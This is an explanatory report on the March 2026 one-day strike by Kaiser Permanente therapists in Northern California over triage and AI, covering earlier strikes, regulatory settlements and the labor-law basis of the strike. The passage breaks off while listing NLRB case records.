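# The March 2026 Strike by Kaiser Permanente Mental Health Workers over AI

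## Kaiser Permanente, its therapists and the terms of the dispute

On March 18, 2026, about 2,400 mental health workers at Kaiser Permanente, one of the largest health care organizations in the United States, held a one-day strike in Northern California. More than 23,000 Kaiser nurses struck in sympathy. The mental health workers are psychologists, social workers, counselors and addiction clinicians, and their union calls them all therapists. The union said that Kaiser was using artificial intelligence (AI) to replace their work. In a message to the therapists two days before the strike, Kaiser Permanente (2026) called the claim that it intends to replace them with AI "categorically untrue."

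### An insurer that treats its own members

Most American health insurers pay other organizations to treat their customers, but Kaiser both insures and treats its own. A health plan collects the premiums, a sister organization runs the hospitals, and a medical group (in Northern California, The Permanente Medical Group) supplies the doctors. Patients see all three as Kaiser. The March message went out under the names of two executives, one from the health plan and hospitals and one from the medical group.

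Kaiser has about 12.6 million members in eight states and Washington, D.C., according to *Kaiser behavioral health workers plan 1-day strike*, from Becker's Behavioral Health. More than 9 million of them are in California, according to *Northern California Kaiser therapists hold 1-day strike over AI patient care concerns* (2026), from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED. The therapists who struck serve the Bay Area, the Central Valley and the Sacramento region, where Kaiser has 4.6 million members, according to a press release from their union, NUHW, *Kaiser mental health strike to start at 6am Wednesday March 18* (2026).

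Kaiser is both the insurer and the clinic, and its members cannot get covered therapy without a referral from it, as NUHW (2026) pointed out in a July 2026 complaint to regulators. The person or software that takes a patient's first request therefore largely determines how soon the patient sees someone and whether that person works for Kaiser or for an outside company. A member who thinks the answer is wrong can call back and argue, or pay for a therapist privately. In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor announced that Kaiser would reimburse at least $28.3 million to patients who had gone outside its network after it delayed or improperly denied their care.

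Kaiser responds that no one has to use the software. The online questionnaire is "an additional path to getting care — not the only path," the company said in a statement in KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*, and every screen displays a phone number for reaching a live person. That is a fair point, but it doesn't address the union's other complaint, which is about who answers the phone.

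### The unions and the agencies

The National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW) represents 19,000 health care workers in California and Hawaii, including more than 4,700 mental health professionals at Kaiser in California. About 2,400 of these professionals work in Northern California and bargain as a separate unit, whose contract expired at the end of September 2025. Those in Southern California have their own contract, signed in May 2025. The difference between what Kaiser accepted in that contract and what it has refused in the north is one of the main pieces of evidence in the dispute.

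The nurses, who were not bargaining over a contract of their own, belong to a different union, the California Nurses Association (CNA), which represents Kaiser's registered nurses in Northern California. The CNA and Local 39 of the Stationary Engineers, who maintain the buildings, both had active contracts with Kaiser when they joined the strike, according to *Kaiser Permanente One-Day Strike Expected to Affect Northern California Locations*, a notice from LACERA, the Los Angeles County employees' pension agency.

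NUHW has complained to three government agencies. It complained to the California Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC), which regulates health plans and can investigate and fine them, about the telephone system in July 2025 and about the online questionnaire in July 2026. The department told CalMatters, a nonprofit news organization that covers the state, that no union had previously filed a complaint against a health plan over algorithms and AI in mental health care. The department is investigating. NUHW also addressed the 2026 complaint to the U.S. Department of Labor, which had announced the reimbursements in February. The union has filed a charge over the telephone system with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that handles charges of unfair labor practices. These are actions that federal labor law forbids employers or unions to take, such as changing working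 conditions without bargaining. The DMHC case is about whether members get the care that state law requires, and the NLRB case is about whether Kaiser had to negotiate with the union first, so Kaiser could win either one and lose the other.

### Triage, and who does it

Triage is the first assessment of a patient, which determines how urgent the case is and what kind of care comes next. Three mental health patients may all begin a call by saying that they feel depressed, but one needs an ambulance, another needs an appointment within 48 hours, and the third can safely wait the ten business days that Kaiser allows for a routine visit.

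According to the union, licensed therapists took these calls in Northern California until 2024. In many places Kaiser had dedicated "triage clinicians," who had graduate degrees, supervised practice and state licenses. According to a complaint to the DMHC by NUHW (2025), a therapist new to triage spent four weeks watching an experienced colleague, then took calls while the colleague watched, and generally needed about a year to become fully competent. Calls lasted 10 to 15 minutes, sometimes longer. The clinician took a brief history, asked about self-harm and harm to others, made a preliminary diagnosis and chose the next step. The clinician could also notice a flat voice or odd speech, and ask a parent about a child's sleep or appetite.

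The union says that in January 2024 Kaiser began sending callers to telephone service representatives instead. These call-center employees work from home and have no clinical license; the job generally requires a high school diploma. They read scripted questions, typically for less than three minutes, then book an appointment or transfer the call. If a patient reports thoughts of harming themselves or someone else, the representatives have instructions to transfer the call immediately to a regional center where licensed clinicians work.

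California law, as NUHW quotes it, lets unlicensed staff ask callers questions on behalf of licensed staff, but bars them from using the answers to "assess, evaluate, advise, or make a decision" about a caller's condition, or to determine when the caller needs to see a professional. Kaiser describes the representatives as clerical staff who make appointments and whom it trains to escalate emergencies, while NUHW says they do triage. The two sides seem to largely agree about who answers the phone, but they dispute whether choosing between an urgent and a routine appointment based on a patient's answers is scheduling or clinical judgment. On the quoted wording, the union has the easier argument, but it is a party to the dispute and also the source of most of the detail about how the calls work. It got the scripts from employees after Kaiser declined to provide them.

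Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker in Oakland who sits on the union's bargaining committee, told NPR that Kaiser moved her from triage to other duties in May 2025 (Chatterjee, 2026, *A strike by therapists spotlights a growing concern*). Harimandir Khalsa said the triage team at Kaiser's Walnut Creek center had nine people when she joined it and three just over three years later (Romeo, 2026, *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients*).

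### Four things called AI

Almost everyone in this dispute uses "AI" loosely, so the term covers four things that have little in common: the scripts that telephone representatives read, the online questionnaire, software that takes notes during appointments, and whatever Kaiser might do under a new contract. It helps to ask whether each involves machine learning, the technique behind chatbots and most of what people now call AI. A machine-learning system gets its behavior from patterns in large amounts of data, while ordinary software follows rules that a person wrote.

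According to the descriptions published so far, the telephone scripts involve no machine learning. An operator reads out one to four questions, and each answer determines whether there is another. In its 2026 complaint, NUHW calls the scripts part of an "algorithm," which is correct in the broad sense of a fixed set of steps. The union went further in its strike notice, writing that "Kaiser telephone operators and artificial intelligence decide the next step," although an operator who is reading a script decides by following it.

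The online questionnaire, which Kaiser calls an E-Visit, is harder to classify. Patients who report anxiety or depression answer up to fifteen multiple-choice questions drawn from two standard questionnaires, the PHQ-9, which scores the severity of depression, and the GAD-7, which does the same for anxiety. The website then recommends a kind of care, and the union says no clinician looks at the answers first. This doesn't require machine learning, because each answer is worth a fixed number of points, and a few lines of conventional code could add them up and compare the total with a cutoff. NUHW concluded that the tool "appears to use PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores" to sort patients. Some news reports have described the questionnaire as using AI, and it might, but nobody outside Kaiser has shown that it does.

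Kaiser has chosen not to say whether the questionnaire uses AI. Its spokesperson Lena Howland told CalMatters that the tool "does not use AI to diagnose patients" or to make clinical decisions or judge medical necessity, but gave no further detail. Another spokesperson said in The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care* (2026) that Kaiser does not share specifics of its internal systems for security and operational reasons. Howland's statement would be true if the questionnaire contained no AI, or if it did but Kaiser did not count a recommendation as a clinical decision. Carolyn Staehle, a therapist in San Francisco, gave the union's reply in its press release, saying, "Whatever Kaiser wants to call it, it's not a human being."

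She has a point, but the AI label may matter less to the regulator than either side's publicity suggests. The state's definition of AI, as NUHW quotes it, includes any machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs." It is debatable whether adding up fifteen answers counts as inferring. But the same section of the law also covers any "algorithm, or other software tool" that a health plan uses to review whether care is medically necessary, and it forbids any of these tools to supplant a provider's decision. The main question is therefore whether the E-Visit makes decisions about medical necessity. NUHW says it does, and Kaiser says those decisions stay with licensed professionals.

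Kaiser's note-taking software is clearly AI. The product, Abridge, records an appointment and drafts the clinical note, and Healthcare Finance News describes it as generative AI. When it announced the rollout, Kaiser Permanente (2024) said that patients must consent and that clinicians review each note before it enters the record. Therapists object mainly on grounds of privacy and pressure to use the software. Marcucci-Morris said in The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) that managers often recommend Abridge to colleagues who are in trouble for late notes, which she considers coercive. Kaiser replied in the same article that it records no one without their knowledge and consent and keeps recordings for no more than 14 days. Abridge does not assess or treat anyone, so any effect on jobs would come from changing how many patients a therapist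 can see in a day.

These three cases make the strike's slogan look rather odd. Therapists have most clearly lost work in telephone triage, but that work went mostly to other people. "The jobs that we did [are] being handled by these telephone service representatives," Khalsa told NPR (2026). Abridge is the clearest case of AI, and it has taken over a chore that many clinicians are glad to lose. Only the E-Visit might involve both AI and lost work for therapists, and Kaiser will not say how it works.

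The word "replace" is also ambiguous. NUHW accuses Kaiser of replacing therapists' work now and of preparing to replace the therapists later. Kaiser mostly answers the second accusation, saying that it has increased its licensed mental health clinicians in Northern California by 25 percent in five years and has never had a reduction in force among them. Those figures could be accurate even if Khalsa's team shrank by two-thirds, because an employer can take a task away from therapists and still employ them, as Kaiser did with Marcucci-Morris. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Chatterjee that she had not yet seen AI replace any jobs in mental health care. That fits what is known about Kaiser, but it doesn't address the complaint about triage.

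The remaining item, a therapist chatbot, does not yet exist at Kaiser, according to KQED's *Is AI Coming for Your Therapist’s Job?*, a podcast episode from before the strike. Insurance Journal's *2,400 Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Strike in California Over AI Concerns* (2026) likewise reported that Kaiser does not currently use AI for therapy. The union fears that the technology will become good enough that Kaiser will want to use it. A chatbot that conducted therapy or triage would almost certainly rely on machine learning, and Chatterjee reported that some technology companies are already building chatbots for triage and patient assessment. NUHW therefore asked for a sentence that Kaiser had accepted in Southern California, stating that the intention of new technology is "not to replace but to assist" therapists. Kaiser declined. Marcucci-Morris recalled its negotiators saying that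 they did not intend to replace therapists, but that they could not predict the future and needed to keep their flexibility. The disagreement is about what the contract would leave Kaiser free to do, so inspecting the software that Kaiser runs today would not settle it.

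## Earlier strikes and penalties over Kaiser's mental health care

The strike of March 2026 followed more than a decade of fines and walkouts over Kaiser's mental health care. In 2013 the California Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC) found that Kaiser was failing to monitor how long patients waited for mental health appointments. It sought a $4 million penalty, which Kaiser agreed to pay the next year. A follow-up survey in 2015 found two problems uncorrected, and in 2017 Kaiser accepted an extensive plan to fix them. The DMHC's *Settlement Agreement* with Kaiser of October 2023 is the source for this history and the best evidence of how the service worked before AI became an issue.

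### A strike in 2018 and a threat in 2019

On December 10, 2018, about 4,000 NUHW members across California began a five-day strike. In *Kaiser Permanente Mental Health Clinicians in California Announce 5-day Strike* (2018), the union said that understaffing forced patients to wait a month or more for therapy, and that Kaiser had about one full-time clinician for every 3,000 of its members, a ratio that had barely changed since 2015. Clinicians also wanted more say over how often they saw a patient and whether that patient got individual or group therapy.

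Kaiser saw the dispute as one about money and productivity. Therapists were expected to spend 75 percent of their time with patients, a target the union had accepted in 2015, and Kaiser argued that lowering it would mean fewer appointments. Kaiser also objected to the union's attempt to stop it from using outside therapists, and said it had increased its own therapists by 30 percent since 2015. That increase is hard to reconcile with a flat ratio of therapists to members, unless membership grew nearly as fast or the two sides were counting differently. Kaiser was right that paperwork takes time away from patients, but the paperwork still has to be done, and therapists said they were doing it in unpaid time or leaving.

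The strike did not produce a contract. In early 2019 Kaiser offered protected time for work between appointments and dedicated staff for after-hours shifts, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Bargaining update and message to KP mental health therapists*. NUHW members still authorized an open-ended strike, then called it off in June, days before it was to begin. The union cited progress in the talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kaiser Permanente mental health workers call off threatened strike*. Its president, Sal Rosselli, said Kaiser was still refusing to put crisis teams in every clinic, which would have spared therapists from canceling on patients who had waited weeks or months.

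Rosselli thought a settlement was "within reach," but reaching one took ten more months and a second five-day strike, in December 2019. The April 2020 contracts raised pay and began six months of joint work to redesign care. In *NUHW members at Kaiser ratify contracts* (2020), the union conceded that the contracts fell short of what members wanted on both pay and patient care. Kaiser Permanente's *Proposals & Initiatives* (2020) included a 15 percent standard for indirect patient care time, the paid hours between appointments for messages, notes and treatment plans. Those hours have been an issue in every strike since.

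### Ten weeks in Northern California

The pandemic increased demand for therapy, and on July 1, 2022, California began requiring health plans to offer patients in treatment a follow-up appointment within 10 business days of the last one. On August 15, about 2,000 Kaiser therapists in Northern California began a ten-week strike.

The Sacramento Bee reported that the two sides had already settled the raises and were deadlocked over working conditions. Therapists described burnout, high turnover and patients waiting up to three months, according to KQED's *Kaiser Mental Health Workers Approve New Contract, Ending 10-Week Strike* (2022). Jenny Butera, who worked in Sacramento, told the Bee that she could see a patient six times a year at best, when the standard is every week or two. Kaiser has often pointed to a national shortage of clinicians, but Marcucci-Morris, the Oakland social worker,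 told KQED there was "only a shortage of clinicians that want to work for Kaiser."

Video appointments had added to the workload. Jennifer Browning, a social worker in Roseville, noted that patients rarely canceled them, which presumably left therapists with fewer free hours to catch up on notes and messages.

Sacramento's mayor, Darrell Steinberg, mediated a deal in October, and the therapists ratified it by 1,561 votes to 36. It gave them nearly two more hours a week for indirect patient care, for a total of about seven. Kaiser also agreed to:

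- hire more therapists and expand crisis services;
- allow more time for children's first assessments;
- set up five joint committees, one of them on patient intake;
- raise pay by 4 percent in the first year and 3 percent in each of the next three.

The hiring promise was difficult to check. Kenneth Rogers, a psychologist in Elk Grove, told the Bee that clinicians would know Kaiser was keeping it if they started seeing their patients more often. The contract ran for four years from September 2021, according to ABC7 News' *'Major Gains': Kaiser Permanente mental health workers vote to ratify new contract* (2022). It therefore expired in September 2025, and the next dispute was partly about changes Kaiser wanted to make to some of its terms.

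### The state settlement of 2023

The California Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC) had begun a broad review of Kaiser's mental health care in May 2022, partly because complaints had risen by 20 percent in 2021, according to its *DMHC, Kaiser Permanente Reach Settlement Agreement* (2023). The department opened a second investigation in August to see whether patients were getting timely care during the strike, since the legal deadlines still apply when therapists walk out.

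Kaiser reported that 111,803 appointments did not take place during the strike, affecting 63,808 patients. Its medical group canceled 69,080 of these, affecting 46,631 people. Kaiser did not give 29,645 of those people a new appointment with its own staff within 10 business days. Investigators doubted the totals because they found other cancellations missing from the records.

Waits were already long before the strike, which made them worse. In 2021, before the new legal limit, the average individual follow-up appointment came 19 business days after the previous one. In the second half of 2022 the average was 21.4 business days, more than twice the limit. Group therapy averaged 5.9 days in that period, and the DMHC found that Kaiser relied on it heavily. Clinicians had recommended or considered groups or classes in 70 of the 100 patient records the department reviewed. Outside therapists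 under contract to Kaiser averaged 8.6 days. That figure is awkward for the union, which has long opposed outsourcing, but the DMHC also found that Kaiser did too little to check the care these therapists gave.

An early version of the argument about questionnaires arose over the same 100 records. State law requires health plans to use criteria from professional associations when they decide how much care a patient needs. None of the records documented those criteria, but they did contain scores from patient questionnaires, including ones for depression and anxiety. An internal Kaiser document let intake staff refer patients with moderate scores to outside therapists, but not patients with severe scores. Kaiser told the DMHC that the scores did not determine where patients were sent. The department's finding partly supports this, because patients with worse scores did not consistently get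 more intensive or more frequent treatment. That evidence points more to Kaiser failing to apply any standard consistently than to a formula sorting its patients.

The DMHC also criticized how new patients got into care, which complicates the union's account of triage. In Northern California, a new request went through a brief clinical review, and most patients then had a remote appointment with a program called Connect 2 Care. Its clinicians assessed patients but generally did not treat them, so patients often had to explain their problems several times. Kaiser counted the assessment as the legally required first appointment and did not track how long patients then waited for a therapist who would treat them.

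In the settlement, Kaiser agreed to reevaluate Connect 2 Care, an intake system run by licensed clinicians that it had developed with NUHW. The regulator required this only a few months before the change in telephone triage, which the union dates to January 2024. In its guide to the agreement, *Kaiser Mental Health Settlement*, NUHW noted that Kaiser had already announced a restructuring of triage. The required review gives Kaiser a reason for the change that is unrelated to AI, but it doesn't explain the choice of unlicensed staff, which the settlement did not call for. Kaiser also promised not to direct patients to group therapy, classes or smartphone apps without an "individualized determination" that these suited them.

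Kaiser acknowledged that it had too few mental health providers, both on staff and under contract, and accepted all of the DMHC's areas of concern. Nobody can use these admissions in another civil or criminal case, but the DMHC can consider them when it sets future penalties. Kaiser said publicly that it "fell short" of its members' expectations, the Orange County Register reported. It also told the DMHC that its annual spending on mental health treatment had risen by $1.1 billion since 2020.

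The agreement required Kaiser to hire an outside consultant and draw up a correction plan. The plan had to cover waiting times, oversight of the medical groups, referrals outside the network, complaints and preparations for future strikes. Kaiser had two years to carry it out, with quarterly progress reports, and then asked for a third year. The department agreed to a new end date of October 10, 2026 (Fernandes, 2025, *Determination re Request for Consultation Period Extension*). Kaiser was still under state supervision for the problems of 2022 when the March 2026 strike took place.

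### Six months in Southern California

The longest strike began in October 2024, when nearly 2,400 NUHW members in Southern California walked out for 196 days. They mainly wanted more time for indirect patient care, higher pay, and the return of pensions that Kaiser had taken away a decade earlier. They were largely asking for what other Kaiser employees already had, including the seven hours for indirect care that their Northern California colleagues had won in 2022.

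The talks moved slowly, with no bargaining between late October and mid-January. De Marco reported in *Kaiser mental health workers return after historic strike, citing gains and gaps* that eight workers held a five-day hunger strike and Governor Gavin Newsom publicly urged the two sides to settle. Steinberg mediated again, this time with Mark Ghaly, a former state health secretary. In May 2025, members approved a four-year contract by 1,937 votes to 31.

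They won part of each demand, according to NUHW's *Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Vote to Ratify Four-Year Contract*. Full-time therapists got five guaranteed hours a week for indirect patient care, up from two but short of seven. Pay would rise by 20 percent over four years, with a $2,500 bonus. The union said this would still leave therapists earning up to 50 percent less than comparable medical staff such as physical therapists. The new pension guarantees an income in retirement and puts the risk of a falling market on Kaiser, but is less generous than the plan nearly all other Kaiser employees have.

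The union argued that better terms would also help patients, because therapists would stay. Citing Kaiser's own data, it said that one in four therapists hired in Southern California between January 2021 and August 2024 had left by the start of the strike. It added that therapists without a traditional pension were twice as likely to leave as those who still had one. That difference may not be due to the pension itself, because therapists who kept it had presumably been at Kaiser longer, and long-serving employees tend to leave less often whatever their benefits.

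### The federal settlement of 2026

The U.S. Department of Labor, which oversees health benefits provided through private employers, announced a settlement with Kaiser on February 10, 2026, five weeks before the strike. Its investigations of Kaiser in California had covered much of the same ground as the state's. The department alleged that Kaiser's networks of mental health providers were inadequate and that Kaiser had "used patient responses to questionnaires to improperly prevent patients from receiving care." The allegation about questionnaires is closer to the union's 2026 complaint than anything else in this history.

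In the U.S. Department of Labor's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), Kaiser acknowledged that it had at times failed to oversee its medical groups properly and that, as a result, providers "may have been permitted to rely on" a score called the behavioral health index when they decided how much care a patient needed. The index combines a patient's answers about well-being, depression, anxiety and daily functioning. Kaiser did not admit that a score had kept anyone from care. In PLANSPONSOR's *Kaiser to Pay $28M in Mental Health Care Settlement With DOL*, a Kaiser spokesperson said the settlement "does not involve current practices or issues."

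The agreement's terms on the E-Visit are more relevant to the current dispute. Kaiser must notify five groups of members that they may be able to reclaim what they paid for outside care between January 2021 and September 2024. One group is people who completed an E-Visit, got a recommendation for self-help or educational material with no contact information for making an appointment, and then had no appointment with a Kaiser provider within three months. The notice only invites members to file a claim, so it doesn't prove that the E-Visit wrongly turned anyone away. But federal officials evidently thought it might have, though they didn't call the tool AI. Kaiser's more recent statement that every screen displays a phone number could still be true if the company has since changed the website.

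Kaiser agreed that the treating clinician will make all decisions about the level and length of care, and that no provider will base those decisions only on the index. It must also report to the department every quarter for two years. The limit on using the index may not cover the E-Visit, which seems to use other questionnaires. The promise that clinicians will make the decisions would cover it if a recommendation from the website counts as a decision about care.

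### Are they $230 million in penalties?

In its announcement of the 2026 strike vote, *Kaiser Permanente Mental Health Therapists in Northern California and Central Valley Authorize ...*, NUHW added the two settlements together and stated that Kaiser had agreed to pay "over $230 million in penalties since 2023." The total is right, but most of the money is not a penalty.

| | State, 2023 | Federal, 2026 | Together |
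|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | $50 million | $2.8 million | $52.8 million |
| Reimbursement to patients | No fixed sum | At least $28.3 million | At least $28.3 million |
| Promised spending | $150 million | No fixed sum | $150 million |
| Total | $200 million | About $31 million | About $231 million |

Fines make up less than a quarter of the total, even if Kaiser has to pay all of them. Kaiser had to pay $40 million of the state fine at once, but owes the other $10 million only if the DMHC concludes, after the correction period, that Kaiser unreasonably failed to meet its obligations. The federal penalty began at $5.7 million, and the department accepted half. The largest item is the $150 million that Kaiser promised to spend over five years on projects it would choose itself, such as training therapists and supporting mental health programs in schools.

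The inflated figure had some basis in the DMHC's announcement, which called its part a "$200 Million Enforcement Action." NUHW's own guide to that settlement divided the money correctly, and "over $230 million in settlements" would have been accurate. The union's release also left a digit out of the number of appointments canceled in 2022, giving it as 11,803. That error favors Kaiser, so carelessness is a better explanation than spin. Either total is small for Kaiser, whose health plan reported revenue of $91.4 billion in 2022, and all the fines together equal about five hours of that revenue.

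### When AI entered the dispute

All of these disputes involved long waits and heavy workloads, but AI barely came up before 2026. NUHW's 2018 strike announcement did not mention it, and when Kaiser promoted "innovative technology" that year, it meant video appointments. The 2022 strike was about time and staffing. The Southern California contract of May 2025 included a sentence on technology assisting therapists, but the union's announcement covered hours, pay and pensions and did not mention that sentence.

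By February 2026 NUHW was accusing Kaiser of wanting "maximum flexibility to replace therapists with artificial intelligence." In the same announcement, the union accused Kaiser of trying to weaken the rules on time between appointments and to outsource more therapy, two complaints that go back at least to 2018. The union was probably, in part, presenting an old dispute as one about AI. But the change to telephone triage was new, and regulators had already objected to how Kaiser used questionnaire scores before the union made AI a reason to strike. The complaint about questionnaires is therefore better supported than the union's description of the problem as AI.

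## The one-day strike of March 18, 2026 and its legal basis

The therapists' contract ran until September 30, 2025, and talks on a new one began that July, according to a Kaiser Permanente message to staff (2025). In August, Kaiser offered raises of 17 percent over four years and presented a proposal on patient access.

Negotiators were still meeting on the day the contract expired. They agreed to give associates (clinicians working toward a license) three years to get licensed instead of two and a half. Union representatives complained that Kaiser was already preparing for a strike, which they took as a sign that it did not want a quick agreement. Kaiser answered in *Key proposals reintroduced at NUHW bargaining* (2025) that the DMHC requires it to plan for continuity of care. This was reasonable, since the 2023 settlement had required Kaiser to prepare better for future strikes.

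When a contract expires, most of its working conditions stay in force by law while the two sides negotiate, but a promise not to strike usually lapses. So from October the union could threaten a strike. According to Kaiser Permanente (2025), the two sides had met 14 times by October 3 and exchanged more than 50 proposals and counterproposals. They settled some smaller matters, including an article on workplace safety in January 2026, but not pay, technology or the rules on therapists' time.

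### The vote and the notice

Voting on a one-day strike ran from late January to Saturday, February 21. The following Monday, the National Union of Healthcare Workers announced that 92 percent of "workers" had voted in favor, just as about 31,000 other Kaiser employees in California and Hawaii were ending a four-week strike over wages and staffing. The San Francisco Chronicle reported the figure more precisely as 92 percent of "participating members," according to a summary in KFF Health News' *Kaiser Mental Health Therapists Vote To Strike Just As Nurses Are Returning*. Neither account gives the turnout, so the share of all 2,400 therapists who voted to strike could be much lower.

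An authorization vote lets union leaders call a strike but doesn't require them to. The two sides met again on February 27, and Kaiser raised its pay offer to 17.5 percent over four years. By March 4 the union had given notice of a March 18 strike, and Kaiser Permanente (2026) told the therapists that the strike was "an unnecessary distraction from negotiations."

The 29th session, on March 12, produced no new proposals and no agreements. By then the two sides had scheduled sessions for March 25 and March 31, so neither can have expected a one-day strike to settle the contract.

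### March 18

The strike ran from 6 a.m. on Wednesday to 6 a.m. on Thursday. (KTVU's local television report, *Thousands of Kaiser nurses, therapists walk off job in one-day strike*, said it ended at 6 p.m., but Kaiser and the union both said it lasted 24 hours.) Therapists picketed Kaiser medical centers in Oakland, Sacramento, Fresno, Santa Clara and Santa Rosa until 2 p.m. Shortly before noon, the Oakland picketers marched down Broadway to Kaiser's headquarters for a rally.

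Nobody seems to have published a count of the therapists who stayed off work. Most news reports give 2,400, which is the number NUHW represents, though KQED wrote "up to 2,400." Two days before the strike, Kaiser had asked each of them to "confirm that you will come to work," and some may have done so. NUHW's account repeats the 2,400 and adds only that "several hundred workers" marched in Oakland. That crowd also included nurses and other supporters, according to *Kaiser mental health therapists strike to uphold patient care* (2026), an eyewitness report in People's World, a left-wing outlet sympathetic to the strike. A poor turnout would have helped Kaiser's case, but Kaiser did not claim one in its next message to the therapists, two weeks later, which is weak evidence that most of them did strike.

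At the rally, speakers talked a lot about AI. Matt Hannan, a psychologist on the bargaining committee, said Kaiser would not give the therapists "language protecting our jobs from AI," and asked, "Who here thinks a bot is smarter than them?" Complaints on the picket lines were more varied. Emma Olsen, a psychologist in Vallejo, told the Associated Press that managers wanted to cut the time therapists have for notes and patients' messages and have them "seeing people back to back to back" (AP's *2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals strike in Northern California over AI concerns*). She told People's World that the real solution was to hire more therapists and invest in the existing ones. Jess Metzinger told KTVU that Kaiser had replaced a 15-minute call with a licensed therapist with "some yes or no questions."

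Some of the rhetoric went beyond the evidence. Raul Figueroa, a therapist in Sacramento, said in NUHW's strike announcement that Kaiser "increasingly wants its patients to rely on chatbots," although Kaiser did not use AI for therapy. Others were more moderate. Khalsa, the triage clinician from Walnut Creek, did not call for a ban but said in NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* (2026), "If AI is utilized, don't keep us clinicians out of the human process."

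In the contract talks, the union wanted the Southern California sentence on technology and limits on layoffs and on sending patients to outside therapists. It also wanted to keep the existing rules on scheduling and indirect patient care time.

Kaiser kept its facilities open. According to LACERA, it warned that it might postpone some appointments and said it would contact affected patients. It did not say afterward how many it had postponed. Kaiser's figures for the ten-week strike in 2022 imply more than 2,000 missed appointments per working day, which gives a very rough idea of the scale. The number in March may well have been lower, since Kaiser had two weeks to rearrange a single day's appointments.

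The one-day strike put little economic pressure on Kaiser, but it also cost the therapists little. During the Southern California strike, NUHW told members in its *Kaiser Strike FAQ* (2024) that its strike fund could cover only the cost of organizing and running the strike. Therapists who strike for months therefore have to live on savings, other work or a hardship fund. In March they lost at most a day's pay and got a great deal of publicity, with the union listing coverage by NPR, The Guardian, the Associated Press and more than a dozen other outlets.

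### Why the union called it an unfair labor practice strike

In every announcement, NUHW called the walkout an "Unfair Labor Practice Strike," based on a charge that Kaiser had overhauled triage "unilaterally." Federal law gives more protection to workers who strike over an employer's illegal conduct than to those who strike only for a better contract.

The National Labor Relations Act requires an employer to bargain in good faith with its workers' union over wages, hours and other working conditions. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), the Supreme Court held that an employer breaks this duty if it changes one of those conditions without bargaining first, even if it is otherwise negotiating sincerely. If no contract is in force, the employer can make a change without the union's consent after giving notice and bargaining to a genuine deadlock. While a contract is in force, it cannot alter the contract's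 terms unless the union agrees. The union says Kaiser began changing telephone triage in January 2024, when the contract had 20 months left.

To win, NUHW would have to show that the change affected the therapists' working conditions and was not just a new way of running a call center. Moving work from a union's members to employees outside the bargaining unit often qualifies. Marcucci-Morris's reassignment and the cuts to Khalsa's team would be obvious evidence. NUHW would also have to show that Kaiser had not bargained over the change. *Complaint seeks to stop Kaiser Permanente from using telephone operators to triage* (NUHW, 2025) says that the union had tried to raise the new system since its introduction and that Kaiser had "refused to discuss the issue."

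Kaiser could argue that the contract already let it assign this work as it liked, or that the union passed up its chance to bargain. The 2023 settlement might help explain why Kaiser reorganized intake, but an employer with a good reason for a change still has to bargain over it. A lot therefore depends on the wording of the old contract and on what the two sides told each other in 2023 and 2024, and the public statements don't cover either.

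The duty to bargain also requires an employer to give a union the relevant information it needs to represent its members, so Kaiser's refusal to hand over the telephone scripts could become a separate violation. The union's announcements, though, describe the triage charge only as one about unilateral change. In an earlier case, the NLRB ordered Kaiser's Permanente Medical Group to stop withholding or delaying information that NUHW had requested. The medical group also opposed the board in court over a similar order, according to a decision on Leagle.

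### Ten days' notice

A union must give a health care employer at least ten days' written notice of a strike or picket, including the date and time. UNAC/UHCP's *FAQ* (2025), written for members of another Kaiser union, explains that this notice lets the employer arrange care for its patients. Workers who strike before the ten days are up can lose their legal protection and be fired. NUHW met the requirement by giving Kaiser at least 14 days' notice.

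### Who can lose a job by striking

Employers generally can't fire workers for a lawful strike, but they can sometimes replace them. If employees strike over pay or other contract terms, the employer may hire permanent replacements and keep them when the strike ends. The Supreme Court accepted this in *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938). Replaced strikers stay on a list for future openings.

Workers who strike over an unfair labor practice are entitled to get their old jobs back once they unconditionally offer to return, even if the employer has to dismiss their replacements. Without this rule, an employer could break the law, wait for its workers to walk out in protest, and then permanently replace them.

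UNAC/UHCP (2026) defined an unfair labor practice strike for its own members as one "to protest an employer's illegal action." A union can't get the extra protection just by using the label, because if the NLRB finds that the employer did nothing unlawful, the workers were ordinary economic strikers all along. But the unlawful conduct only has to be one of the causes of the strike. Marcucci-Morris told NPR that "part of" the strike was about "the erosion of licensed triage." If the charge is sound, the strikers would keep the protection even if they also gave speeches about AI and paperwork.

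The risk on March 18 was small under either rule. Kaiser was not going to recruit 2,400 permanent replacement therapists and check their licenses for a one-day strike, and it had said the previous October that it already had more than 100 openings for licensed mental health staff. The protection would matter much more in a long strike. It probably also reassured therapists who were nervous about striking.

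### A charge about triage, headlines about AI

The law also helps explain why the strike seemed to be about triage as well as AI, which was the more newsworthy issue. The duty to bargain doesn't oblige an employer to agree to anything, so Kaiser could lawfully refuse to promise that technology would not replace therapists, as long as it discussed the proposal in good faith. A strike over that refusal alone would have been an economic strike. The triage charge gave the union a better legal position.

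AP's headline said the therapists were striking "over AI concerns," and its article described a fear about what Kaiser might do later. But the charge, as KTVU summarized it, is that Kaiser has already moved the screening of callers from licensed clinicians to less qualified staff.

AI is somewhat relevant to the charge. KQED reported that the union objects to the telephone operators and the online questionnaire as parts of the same change. But the legal argument would be just as strong if Kaiser had assigned every caller to a person with a paper script. If NUHW wins, it will have shown that Kaiser should have bargained before changing triage, but not that AI took anyone's job or that the new system is worse for patients.

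### What the labor board's records show

A charge is only an accusation. The NLRB's regional office, in this case Oakland's, investigates it and dismisses it if it lacks merit. If the office finds merit and the parties don't settle, it issues a formal complaint, and an administrative law judge hears the case. The losing side can appeal to the board and then to the courts. The process can take years.

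Three of NUHW's charges against Kaiser's medical group appear in the NLRB's public case records, but none of the entries mentions triage. They list only a legal category and a few dates:

- NLRB's *The Permanente Medical Group, Inc. (TPMG)* (2024) records a charge of August 2024 over unilateral changes. The agency put it on hold in May 2025 in favor of the grievance process, and approved the union's request to withdraw it that August.
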